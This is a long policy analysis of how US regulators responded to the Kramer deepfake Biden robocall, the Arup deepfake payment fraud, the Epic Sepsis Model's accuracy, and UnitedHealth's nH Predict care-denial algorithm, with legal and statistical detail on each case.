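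The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in the AT&T case leaves the fine in place, but Kramer, like the carriers, can wait for the Justice Department to sue before he pays anything. The department would have strong evidence, including his emails and interview. Federal law generally gives the government five years to sue for a civil penalty. Courts have disagreed about when that period begins, but it cannot end before January 2029.

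### An acquittal and an uncontested judgment

New Hampshire brought its own case in May 2024. Kramer faced more than two dozen criminal charges, including felony voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Fortune (2024). On June 13, 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted him of all the charges it considered, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). His lawyers had argued that the primary was meaningless because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. Juries do not give reasons, so it is not known whether that argument decided the case.

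The acquittal and the fine are consistent. The state had to prove its charges beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil penalty requires less proof. The charges also concerned voting and impersonation, whereas the fine concerned the number on the caller ID.

The League of Women Voters, a nonpartisan voting organization, and three voters sued in federal court in March 2024 under the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 telephone law and state election laws. The magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) names Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo as defendants. The court refused to dismiss the claims against Voice Broadcasting and Life, according to the National Law Review, and all three companies later settled. In a consent judgment of May 29, 2025, Voice Broadcasting and Life acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters", the League reported.

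Kramer refused to take part in the lawsuit, so in November 2025 the judge ruled against him by default and ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters, according to The Center Square. He responded that he would not pay the $22,500, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. Kramer did not defend himself against the fine or the damages, only against the criminal charges, and he won that case.

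### The election commission and deepfakes

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law, which includes a ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation". The ban covers candidates and their employees or agents who falsely claim to speak for another candidate in a damaging way. A separate provision covers anyone who impersonates a candidate to raise money, which Kramer was not doing. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but said that his contract was to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania and that the campaign knew nothing about the calls. If so, he was acting for himself, and the ban probably did not cover him.

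In July 2023, six months before the robocall, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to revise its rules to make clear that the ban covers deliberately deceptive AI ads. The FEC declined on September 19, 2024, by three votes to one with two abstentions, according to the AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. It instead voted five to one to approve an interpretive rule that the existing ban covers AI. It reasoned that the ban is "technology neutral", as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* quotes from the decision. The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, described the rule as non-binding guidance.

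The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* reports Cooksey's concern that a new regulation would exceed the FEC's statutory powers. Public Citizen thought the FEC was avoiding an easy decision, and argued in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the existing ban fits deepfakes exactly. A new regulation would have changed little in Kramer's case, because he apparently did not act for a candidate, and only Congress can extend the ban to people like him.

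Perkins Coie noted that the FCC was considering its own rule at the time, which would have required political ads to disclose AI-generated content. Cooksey objected that this intruded on the FEC's jurisdiction. Neither agency had a binding rule on AI in political advertising during the dispute.

### Who paid, and what the toolmaker owed

The FCC requires the first carrier that handles a call to attach a digital signature, which includes a rating of how much the carrier trusts the displayed number. According to the FCC, Lingo gave the spoofed calls its highest rating without checking the number. The agency proposed a $2 million fine in May 2024, and Lingo settled for $1 million on August 21. Lingo also agreed to vet its customers more thoroughly and to hire a senior manager who understands the signature system.

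The fine, Lingo's settlement and the damages add up to $7,022,500. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million of that, and Kramer has apparently paid none of the rest. The carrier may therefore have paid more than the man who planned the calls.

Officials acted quickly, partly because agencies cooperated. But they also benefited from an existing system for tracing ordinary robocalls, and from Kramer's decision to use the number of someone who would recognize the problem and report it. The calls had still ended before any authority knew about them, and Sullivan spent the time until the primary trying to correct the message herself.

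No agency penalized ElevenLabs, and the voters did not sue it. The company suspended the account behind the recording, though no federal rule required this. The FCC's rules did not apply to ElevenLabs because it was not a carrier and had placed no calls. The FTC might have argued that offering voice cloning without adequate checks was unfair under Section 5, but it would have had to show substantial injury to consumers, and misleading someone about an election does not easily meet that test. Federal rules required Lingo to know that its customer could use Sullivan's number before giving the calls its highest rating, but did not require ElevenLabs to check whether its user had permission to clone Biden's voice.

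## Deepfake payment fraud: many agencies and no owner

In the same month as the fake Biden robocall, fraudsters used deepfakes, AI imitations of real people's faces and voices, to steal about $25.6 million from the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. US authorities traced the robocall to Steve Kramer in 17 days, while Hong Kong police were still investigating the Arup theft five months later. If the theft had happened in the United States, far more agencies would have had some power over it than over the robocall, but none would have been required to recover the money.

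### Fifteen transfers from Arup

In mid-January 2024, an employee in Arup's Hong Kong finance department received a message about a secret transaction, seemingly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the South China Morning Post. He had doubts at first, but then joined a video meeting where he saw what looked like the financial officer and other colleagues. Police told the broadcaster RTHK (2024) that he was the only real person on the call.

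Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five Hong Kong bank accounts, an average of roughly US$1.7 million per transfer. Fortune (2024) reported that he discovered the fraud when he checked with head office. All 15 payments had gone through by the time the police heard about it on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

The deepfake was cruder than the first reports suggested. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, police believed the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using public video and audio of the financial officer. Nobody on the screen could respond to the employee, so a single question might have exposed the fraud. The fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and gave the remaining instructions by instant message. *LCQ9* mentions no arrests or recovered money in the case.

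A similar fraud in Singapore ended much better. On March 25, 2025, a company employee joined a Zoom meeting with a deepfake of his chief executive, and the next day he sent more than $499,000 to a local account. The fraudsters moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. He discovered the fraud one day after paying, when they asked for another $1.4 million. The Singapore Police Force (2025) and its Hong Kong counterpart recovered more than S$670,000, about the whole sum. The two cases differed greatly in the amount stolen and also in how long the fraudsters had to move the money.

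### Who could have acted in the United States

If the employee had worked in New York and the five accounts had been at American banks, several agencies would have had authority at each stage.

| Stage | Agencies with power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Video or voice tool | FTC, under Section 5 | No federal rule makes toolmakers check that a person agreed to the imitation |
| Messages and meeting | FTC for online services; FCC for telephone calls | The FCC's robocall rules do not cover an online meeting |
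| Sending bank | Bank supervisors; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) for consumer accounts; Treasury for reports of suspicious activity | The order came from a real employee |
| Receiving accounts | Bank supervisors and Treasury; Justice Department for people who lend their accounts to criminals | A stolen or AI-made identity can pass the checks |
| Cash-out | Treasury for cryptocurrency exchanges; FBI and Secret Service for tracing and seizure | The money often leaves the country |

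The FTC's authority does not extend from the second stage to the third, because Section 5 excludes banks. The FBI has the broadest jurisdiction, since wire fraud is a federal crime at every stage. One of its teams also asks banks to freeze stolen transfers, which works best in the first few days. Payments spread over a week, like Arup's, would have used up most of that time.

The FTC's impersonation rule fits the faked meeting. Since April 2024 it has banned posing as a government body, a business or an officer of either, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. Such impersonation already violated Section 5, but the rule lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties, as the FTC explained when adopting it. Those remedies help only if the agency can find the impersonator and the impersonator has money that a US court can reach.

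The FTC's impersonation rule does not cover someone who clones the voice of a victim's grandchild, because a grandchild is neither a business nor a government body. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether companies should be liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation. Legal Dive noted that this could include makers of AI and payment tools. The FTC published a further notice on the proposal in December 2024 (Justia, *Federal Trade Commission December 26, 2024*, 2024) but does not appear to have adopted the extension.

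Treasury has concentrated on the banks. On November 13, 2024, its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert on deepfakes (FinCEN, 2024). Banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, and in their reports they described criminals using AI to open accounts and funnel stolen money through them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024). The alert lists warning signs, such as a customer who blames a glitch during a live identity check and tries to switch to another means of communication. FinCEN also asks banks to put a standard code in their reports so that it can find the deepfake cases, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*.

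These warning signs could help a bank notice the accounts receiving the money. They would help the sending bank less in a case like Arup's, where the deepfake fooled the employee and the bank dealt with a genuine customer. The alert also doesn't require any bank to repay a victim.

### Thirteen agencies and no common strategy

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025) counted 13 agencies working against scams. It found no government-wide strategy, no common definition of a scam and no single estimate of losses. In March 2026, Bagdoyan told Congress on GAO's behalf that the agencies share some complaint data but otherwise work largely independently (*Consumer Protection*, 2026). FTC officials had told GAO that no single agency has jurisdiction over every kind of scam. Treasury officials thought a fully coordinated strategy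 might be hard to carry out because so many mandates overlap.

The lack of a definition makes even the size of the problem hard to measure. The FBI estimated that it received about 589,400 scam complaints in 2023, with losses of $10.55 billion. The FTC, allowing for unreported cases, estimated that consumers lost $158.3 billion to fraud that year, fifteen times as much.

GAO made 16 recommendations to the FBI, the FTC and the CFPB, including one that the FBI lead work on a strategy. By mid-2026 the FBI had paused that work to carry out a new executive order. It was waiting for Congress to pass a law before settling on a definition, and it thought agencies such as the FTC were better placed to estimate losses. The FTC replied that it already publishes estimates. The CFPB wanted to see what the other two did before deciding whether to act. GAO still listed its recommendations on strategy, definition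 and estimates as open.

President Trump signed the executive order on March 6, 2026. In it, he called for a review of the government's tools against cybercrime and a plan to deal with the criminal groups that run scam centers (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He also told the Justice Department to recommend a way to compensate victims from seized money (Skadden, *White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order*, 2026). In November the administration opened a Threat Disruption Center, which brings together more than 30 federal agencies and over 440 state and local partners. Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime* (2026) reports that the center will use an AI platform from TRM Labs to sort victims' reports and trace their money. A few days later, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had acted against more than 800 defendants since the order.

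This is more coordination than GAO found in 2025, and faster tracing could help as it did in Singapore. But the center mainly acts after a victim has paid, and few victims have got their money back so far. In October 2026, Democrats on Congress's Joint Economic Committee reported that the government could not say how much it had seized from overseas scam compounds or returned to victims. ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) cites an FBI figure of $336 million returned in 2025. That is less than 2% of the nearly $18 billion in cyberfraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI that year.

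Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose about 25% in 2025, to almost $21 billion, and cryptocurrency accounted for more than half, according to Claims Journal. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates of the true annual figure as high as $500 billion. These totals all include ordinary scams as well as deepfakes.

### Why it matters who sends the money

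Whether a victim gets a refund from the bank usually depends on who started the transfer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers against unauthorized transfers, meaning those that someone else starts without the consumer's authority and that don't benefit the consumer. If a fraudster persuades the consumer to send the money, which lawyers call an induced payment, the transfer is generally authorized, and the bank owes nothing under the act.

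Suppose that $10,000 leaves a checking account through a payment app.

| How the money left | Most the account holder can lose |
|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password, and the customer told the bank within two business days of finding out | $50 |
| The same theft, but the customer took a month to tell the bank | $500 |
| A caller with a cloned voice talked the customer into revealing a login code, then made the transfer; the customer reported it within two business days | $50 |
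| A caller with a cloned voice talked the customer into making the transfer | $10,000 |
| A company employee made the transfer from the company's account after a deepfake meeting | $10,000 |

A customer fooled by a cloned voice can lose $50 or $10,000, depending on who entered the payment. The official commentary on the federal rules treats a transfer as unauthorized if a thief got the means of access through fraud, so a customer who is tricked into revealing a code is still protected. It is less clear who started a payment when the customer's own AI agent made it. Banks may still choose to repay customers who were tricked into making a payment themselves, and banks on the Zelle payment network have refunded some victims of impostors since 2023 under the network's rules.

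Businesses have less protection, because the 1978 act covers only accounts held for personal or household purposes. Business wire transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. A company and its bank typically agree on a security procedure, such as approval by two employees. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company usually bears the loss even when a thief sent the order. In a fraud like Arup's, the company's position is even weaker because an employee authorized to make payments gave the instructions.

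The receiving bank is usually not liable either. Under Article 4A, it can rely on the account number in a payment order unless it actually knows that the number and the name belong to different people. In *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against a metal company that had sent more than $550,000 to a fraudster's account, because the company had not shown that the credit union actually knew about the mismatch.

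Banks have long argued that the 1978 act does not apply to consumers' wire transfers either. New York's attorney general disputes this. Oetken's *Opinion and Order* concerns her claim that Citibank violated the act when thieves stole money from customers' accounts by wire. Even if she wins, the act would not cover customers whom a fraudster persuaded to send the wire themselves.

### The federal and New York cases over Zelle

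The CFPB enforces the 1978 act against the largest banks. In December 2024 it sued Early Warning Services, which runs Zelle, and three of the banks that own it over fraud on the network. The bureau dropped the case in 2025 after President Trump fired its leader and his administration halted nearly all its work, Fortune (2025) reported. That August, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Early Warning Services in state court. The company moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back in February 2026, according to *NY AG's Zelle Fraud Suit Sent Back To State Court* (Hill, 2026).

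New York Attorney General Letitia James alleges that Zelle lacked critical safety features and that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion from its users as a result. On July 20, 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond allowed nearly all of James's claims to proceed, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported. The judge decided only that the allegations would support a case if true, and Early Warning Services, which operates Zelle, plans to appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud* (2026). Because the case concerns the network's design, it could succeed without changing the federal rule on induced payments. A win would bind Early Warning Services but create no general duty for banks elsewhere.

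The company responds that fraud and scams make up just 0.02% of Zelle transactions, Payment Expert (2026) reported. That percentage does not measure how much money victims lost. Zelle also argues that scams begin long before any payment, with criminals manipulating people. This is fair, since a bank sees only the end of a fraud that may have started on a social network or a phone line. Zelle further argues that guaranteed refunds would open "the floodgates to more scams", a claim that Britain has tested.

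### Britain's refund rule

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to repay most consumers who send money to a fraudster through the country's main instant payment system. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives banks a reason to check more carefully who they open accounts for. Repayment is limited to £85,000 per claim. The Payment Systems Regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Firms can deduct up to £100 unless the victim is vulnerable, and can refuse to repay customers who were complicit or particularly careless.

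The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims received £249.6 million in the year to March 2026, and that firms repaid 89% of the money lost in covered scams in the last quarter of that period. *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, estimates that the rule cut losses by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and reports that the share of losses repaid rose from 54% to 65%. The 65% figure is lower than the regulator's 89% because it includes scams the rule doesn't cover.

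Consumers made 15% fewer claims in the rule's first year than in the year before, and firms rejected only 3% for lack of care, according to FStech's *PSR reveals 88% of money lost to APP scams reimbursed*. However, the regulator commissioned the Frontier study, and some fraudsters may have switched to payments that the rule does not cover, such as international transfers and cryptocurrency. British banks were also already repaying about half of losses before the rule, so a similar rule could have different effects in the United States. The regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on changes to the policy, including its limits and exceptions, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

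The rule would not have helped Arup even if the fraud had taken place in London, because it protects only consumers, small charities and the smallest businesses.

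## Medical algorithms: a hospital sepsis alarm and an insurer's care predictor

When a medical algorithm is used, a patient's protection depends on what the software is for and who pays for the care. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, and nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Both came into wide use before any regulator had tested their accuracy.

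### What the sepsis alarm caught and missed

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognize as it develops. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model uses the patient's record to calculate a risk score every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert.

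According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent test. They looked back at 38,455 hospitalizations at their medical center in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

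| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Its precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that were right. This was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model's specificity, the share of hospitalizations without sepsis that set off no alert, was 83%.

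When the model raised no alert, the patient was free of sepsis 95% of the time. But 93% of all the hospitalizations involved no sepsis, so the absence of an alert gave doctors little new information.

All of these measures depend on the hospital's alert threshold, except the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospitalization with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

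Singh explained the difference in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was less useful to patients and hospitals, but did not think its analysis was wrong.

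Epic replied that the hospital's alert threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but caught fewer sepsis cases, and it would not have changed the AUC. Epic also pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have helped them, but there was only one such patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

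The Michigan study covered a single medical center, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the original model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not tell from Epic's figures how well the model would work on its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, so most alerts were still false. These results exclude patients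 who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. Such patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The second version is an improvement, but many hospitals do not have it. Epic told the researchers that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025 and that more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

### Why hospitals could use it without FDA review

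Software intended to help diagnose a disease is normally a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out and interprets.

| To be exempt, software must | How a sepsis alarm fares |
|---|---|
| Not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | It may pass if it uses single lab results, but not if it analyzes hourly heart-rate readings |
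| Display, analyze or print medical information | It can pass, since diagnoses and ordinary lab results count |
| Support or give recommendations to a health professional | It fails if it produces a specific diagnosis or directive |
| Let the professional review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on it | It fails if the decision is too urgent for a proper review |

When Epic released its model, the FDA had published only a draft interpretation of these conditions. A company could plausibly argue that a sepsis score merely supported a doctor's judgment. In September 2022 the FDA issued final guidance that "significantly narrows" the exemption compared with its 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). The FDA's examples of medical devices now included software that analyzes a patient's information to detect sepsis and raises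 an alarm. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had at that point cleared neither Epic's sepsis tool nor the one from its competitor Cerner.

The FDA's main concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. A doctor under time pressure may follow a false alarm, or overlook a sick patient because no alarm sounded. The second error matters because, based on the Michigan figures, a doctor who relied on the alarm would have missed two-thirds of the cases.

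The FDA's guidance had little visible effect on hospitals. Sepsis tools stayed in routine use, and there was no public sign afterward that a hospital had turned one off for legal reasons or that the FDA had acted against a hospital for using one. The guidance is also not binding. If the FDA took a company to court, it would have to show that the statute itself makes the software a device, and since *Loper Bright* a judge would not have to defer to the agency's interpretation.

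Software companies opposed the 2022 guidance, and an industry group, the CDS Coalition, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw it. The agency refused in January 2025. A year later, according to the National Law Review, it relaxed some of the positions it had defended. It published the revised guidance on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment, and reissued it on January 29 with a small correction.

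The main change concerns software that offers one specific solution instead of a list of options. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. This policy can cover a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from ordinary records, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

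The FDA still lists sepsis alarms as devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and for sepsis this seems right. The exemption still covers only software for health professionals, so it excludes chatbots that offer patients mental health treatment.

### Two sepsis tools that the FDA authorized

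In April 2024 the FDA authorized its first AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. The tool uses 22 measurements to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours, according to MedTech Dive. Prenosis used the "de novo" route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Once the FDA has authorized a device this way, later products can qualify by showing they are substantially equivalent to it.

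In 2026 the FDA cleared a second tool, developed at Johns Hopkins University and sold by Bayesian Health. Several health systems had been using it since 2023, according to 24x7's *FDA Approves AI Early Warning System Hospital Sepsis Detection*, so even this tool reached patients before it was cleared. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Clears AI-Based Sepsis Detection System for Approval* reports that acting on the tool's alerts can reduce in-hospital sepsis deaths by 18%.

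A flag from the Bayesian Health tool meant that a patient was about four times as likely as average to have sepsis, while an alert from Epic's original model in Michigan meant less than twice as likely. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* gives the tool's precision as 11.7%, which is no better than that of Epic's model, but only about 3% of the patients in the Bayesian Health test had sepsis, compared with 7% in Michigan. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted alerts differently.

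FDA authorization makes a tool's limits easier to see, though it does not guarantee few false alarms. The Bayesian Health summary, for example, states that the company has not validated the tool for children, maternity patients or unstabilized trauma patients. Makers of authorized devices must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In Epic's case, university researchers discovered the problem. They could do so because their own hospital used the model and kept the records.

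### Transparency, discrimination and accuracy claims

Three other authorities can address parts of the problem. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which certifies health-records software, issued the first federal requirement to explain such models. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give customers 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply with it, including how the tools were trained and tested. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer could supply an inaccurate tool and still comply by disclosing the required information.

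Even so, this information would have helped a hospital decide whether to use Epic's model. Epic said in 2021 that customers could already see the model's formula and accuracy figures, but outsiders could not easily check them. In December 2025 the office proposed removing the disclosure requirement as part of a deregulation program. The proposal would again leave hospitals dependent on their contracts and on what a developer chooses to reveal.

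The Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services enforces a ban on discrimination by hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funds. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule has required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A federal court later struck down the rule's extension to gender identity but left the rest of the duty on decision tools in place. The duty falls on the hospital, however, and covers only discrimination, so it would not address the danger from a tool like Epic's model if the tool missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group of patients.

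Texas attorney general Ken Paxton used consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious false statements, of less than one in 100,000. Paxton alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and settled in September 2024 without paying a penalty. For five years, it must explain how it calculates any accuracy figure it advertises and warn customers about known harmful uses of its products.

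Because the case was about advertising, Paxton did not have to show that the software was a medical device or that it had injured anyone. This approach can therefore reach software that the FDA does not review. It would be harder to use against Epic, since Epic's figures may have been correct under its own definition of sepsis. If a company makes no claims about accuracy, there may be no deception to prove, even if its product works poorly.

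### How oversight of nH Predict depends on who pays

nH Predict comes from naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave the hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 for over $1 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The program estimates what help a patient will need and for how long, for example in a skilled nursing facility after a stroke. The software may never go near a doctor's treatment decision, but if an insurer stops paying on the date it predicts, many patients have to leave.

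The dispute over nH Predict concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits for a fixed payment per member. If an insurer used nH Predict for customers outside Medicare Advantage, other authorities would be responsible. Suppose three patients have the same injury, nH Predict predicts 14 days of care for each, and the insurer stops paying on day 14.

| Who pays for the patient's plan | Main authority | Rules on algorithms |
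|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) | A prediction alone cannot justify ending care |
| An employer that pays claims from its own funds | Labor Department | No specific rule, but the plan must give denied claims a full and fair review |
| The patient, through an individual policy | State insurance regulator | Depends on the state |

If an employer buys coverage from an insurer instead of paying claims itself, the state regulates the insurance policy and the Labor Department oversees the employer's plan. The insurer's staff and software and the medical question could be the same in all of these cases. The FTC could not easily fill the gaps, because its power over insurance depends on how far state law already regulates the conduct.

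Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary when an insurer uses AI. This rule does not protect patients whose employers pay claims themselves, even if UnitedHealth administers the plan, because a 1974 federal law on employee benefits prevents states from treating those employers as insurers. These patients can sue under federal law for the unpaid benefit, but generally cannot recover compensation for an injury that the denial caused.

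Federal standards for Medicare Advantage override most state law, but not licensing laws or rules on insurers' financial soundness, so CMS has most of the responsibility.

### The Senate's figures and Medicare's rules

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, published previously unreleased figures. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff examined prior authorization, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before receiving care, using more than 280,000 pages of documents obtained from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care in nursing and rehabilitation facilities in 2019, 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, its denial rate rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022.

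Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. This could happen because post-hospital care made up only a small share of all requests. If it were 2%, for example, a 14-point rise in its denial rate would raise the overall rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. Insurers had to publish only the overall rate, so CMS could not have seen the rise in post-hospital denials in its own data. The Senate staff recommended that CMS collect figures for each type of care.

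UnitedHealthcare was automating its reviews during these years. In early 2021, one of its committees examined a model that sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those staff had to review. Tests had shown faster reviews and more denials. In its minutes, the committee attributed the increase in denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. It tentatively approved the model the following month. A 2022 presentation on naviHealth described a care coordinator using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient who was still in the hospital.

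None of this proves that nH Predict caused the increase. The company introduced several changes at once, and the Senate staff found the figures troubling whether software or human discretion caused them. CVS also introduced AI to reduce spending on nursing facilities, but its denial rate stayed fairly stable, while it required prior approval for many more requests. The insurers also had a financial reason to deny this care with or without an algorithm. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home visits.

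A high denial rate also doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. In 2022, the health department's inspector general reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. More recent inspector general reports were consistent with the Senate's findings on care after a hospital stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. KFF also notes that insurers often reverse these denials when patients appeal. Insurers may still save money if few patients appeal.

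CMS had already tightened its rules. Since 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer may deny care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. CMS explained in a memo of February 6, 2024, that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but cannot end care based on that prediction without first reassessing the individual patient. A doctor or other suitable health professional must also review any denial based on medical necessity.

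These rules target the decision, so they apply whether or not the software counts as AI. But they are hard to enforce if a reviewer formally makes each decision and almost always follows the prediction. The Senate staff warned about such rubber-stamping and urged CMS to guard against it. In November 2024 CMS proposed additional safeguards on insurers' use of AI, but it left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025, leaving the existing 2024 requirements in place.

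### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two deceased Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in November 2023. They allege that nH Predict overrode doctors' judgment and led the company to wrongfully deny care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*. The news site STAT had reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours.

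UnitedHealth denies the allegations. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the subsidiary that includes naviHealth, said the company uses the program as a guide to what help a patient may need in the facility and at home, not to make coverage decisions. The spokesperson said the company bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. The Senate documents show staff using nH Predict when planning a patient's care, but they do not settle whether it took the place of physicians when the company refused to pay, which the families must show.

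Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those points. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and a court does not need to apply the Medicare statute to examine whether the company kept that promise. The families' case therefore depends on the wording of those documents. Members of a plan that made no such promise might have no comparable claim, even if their insurer used the same software in the same way.

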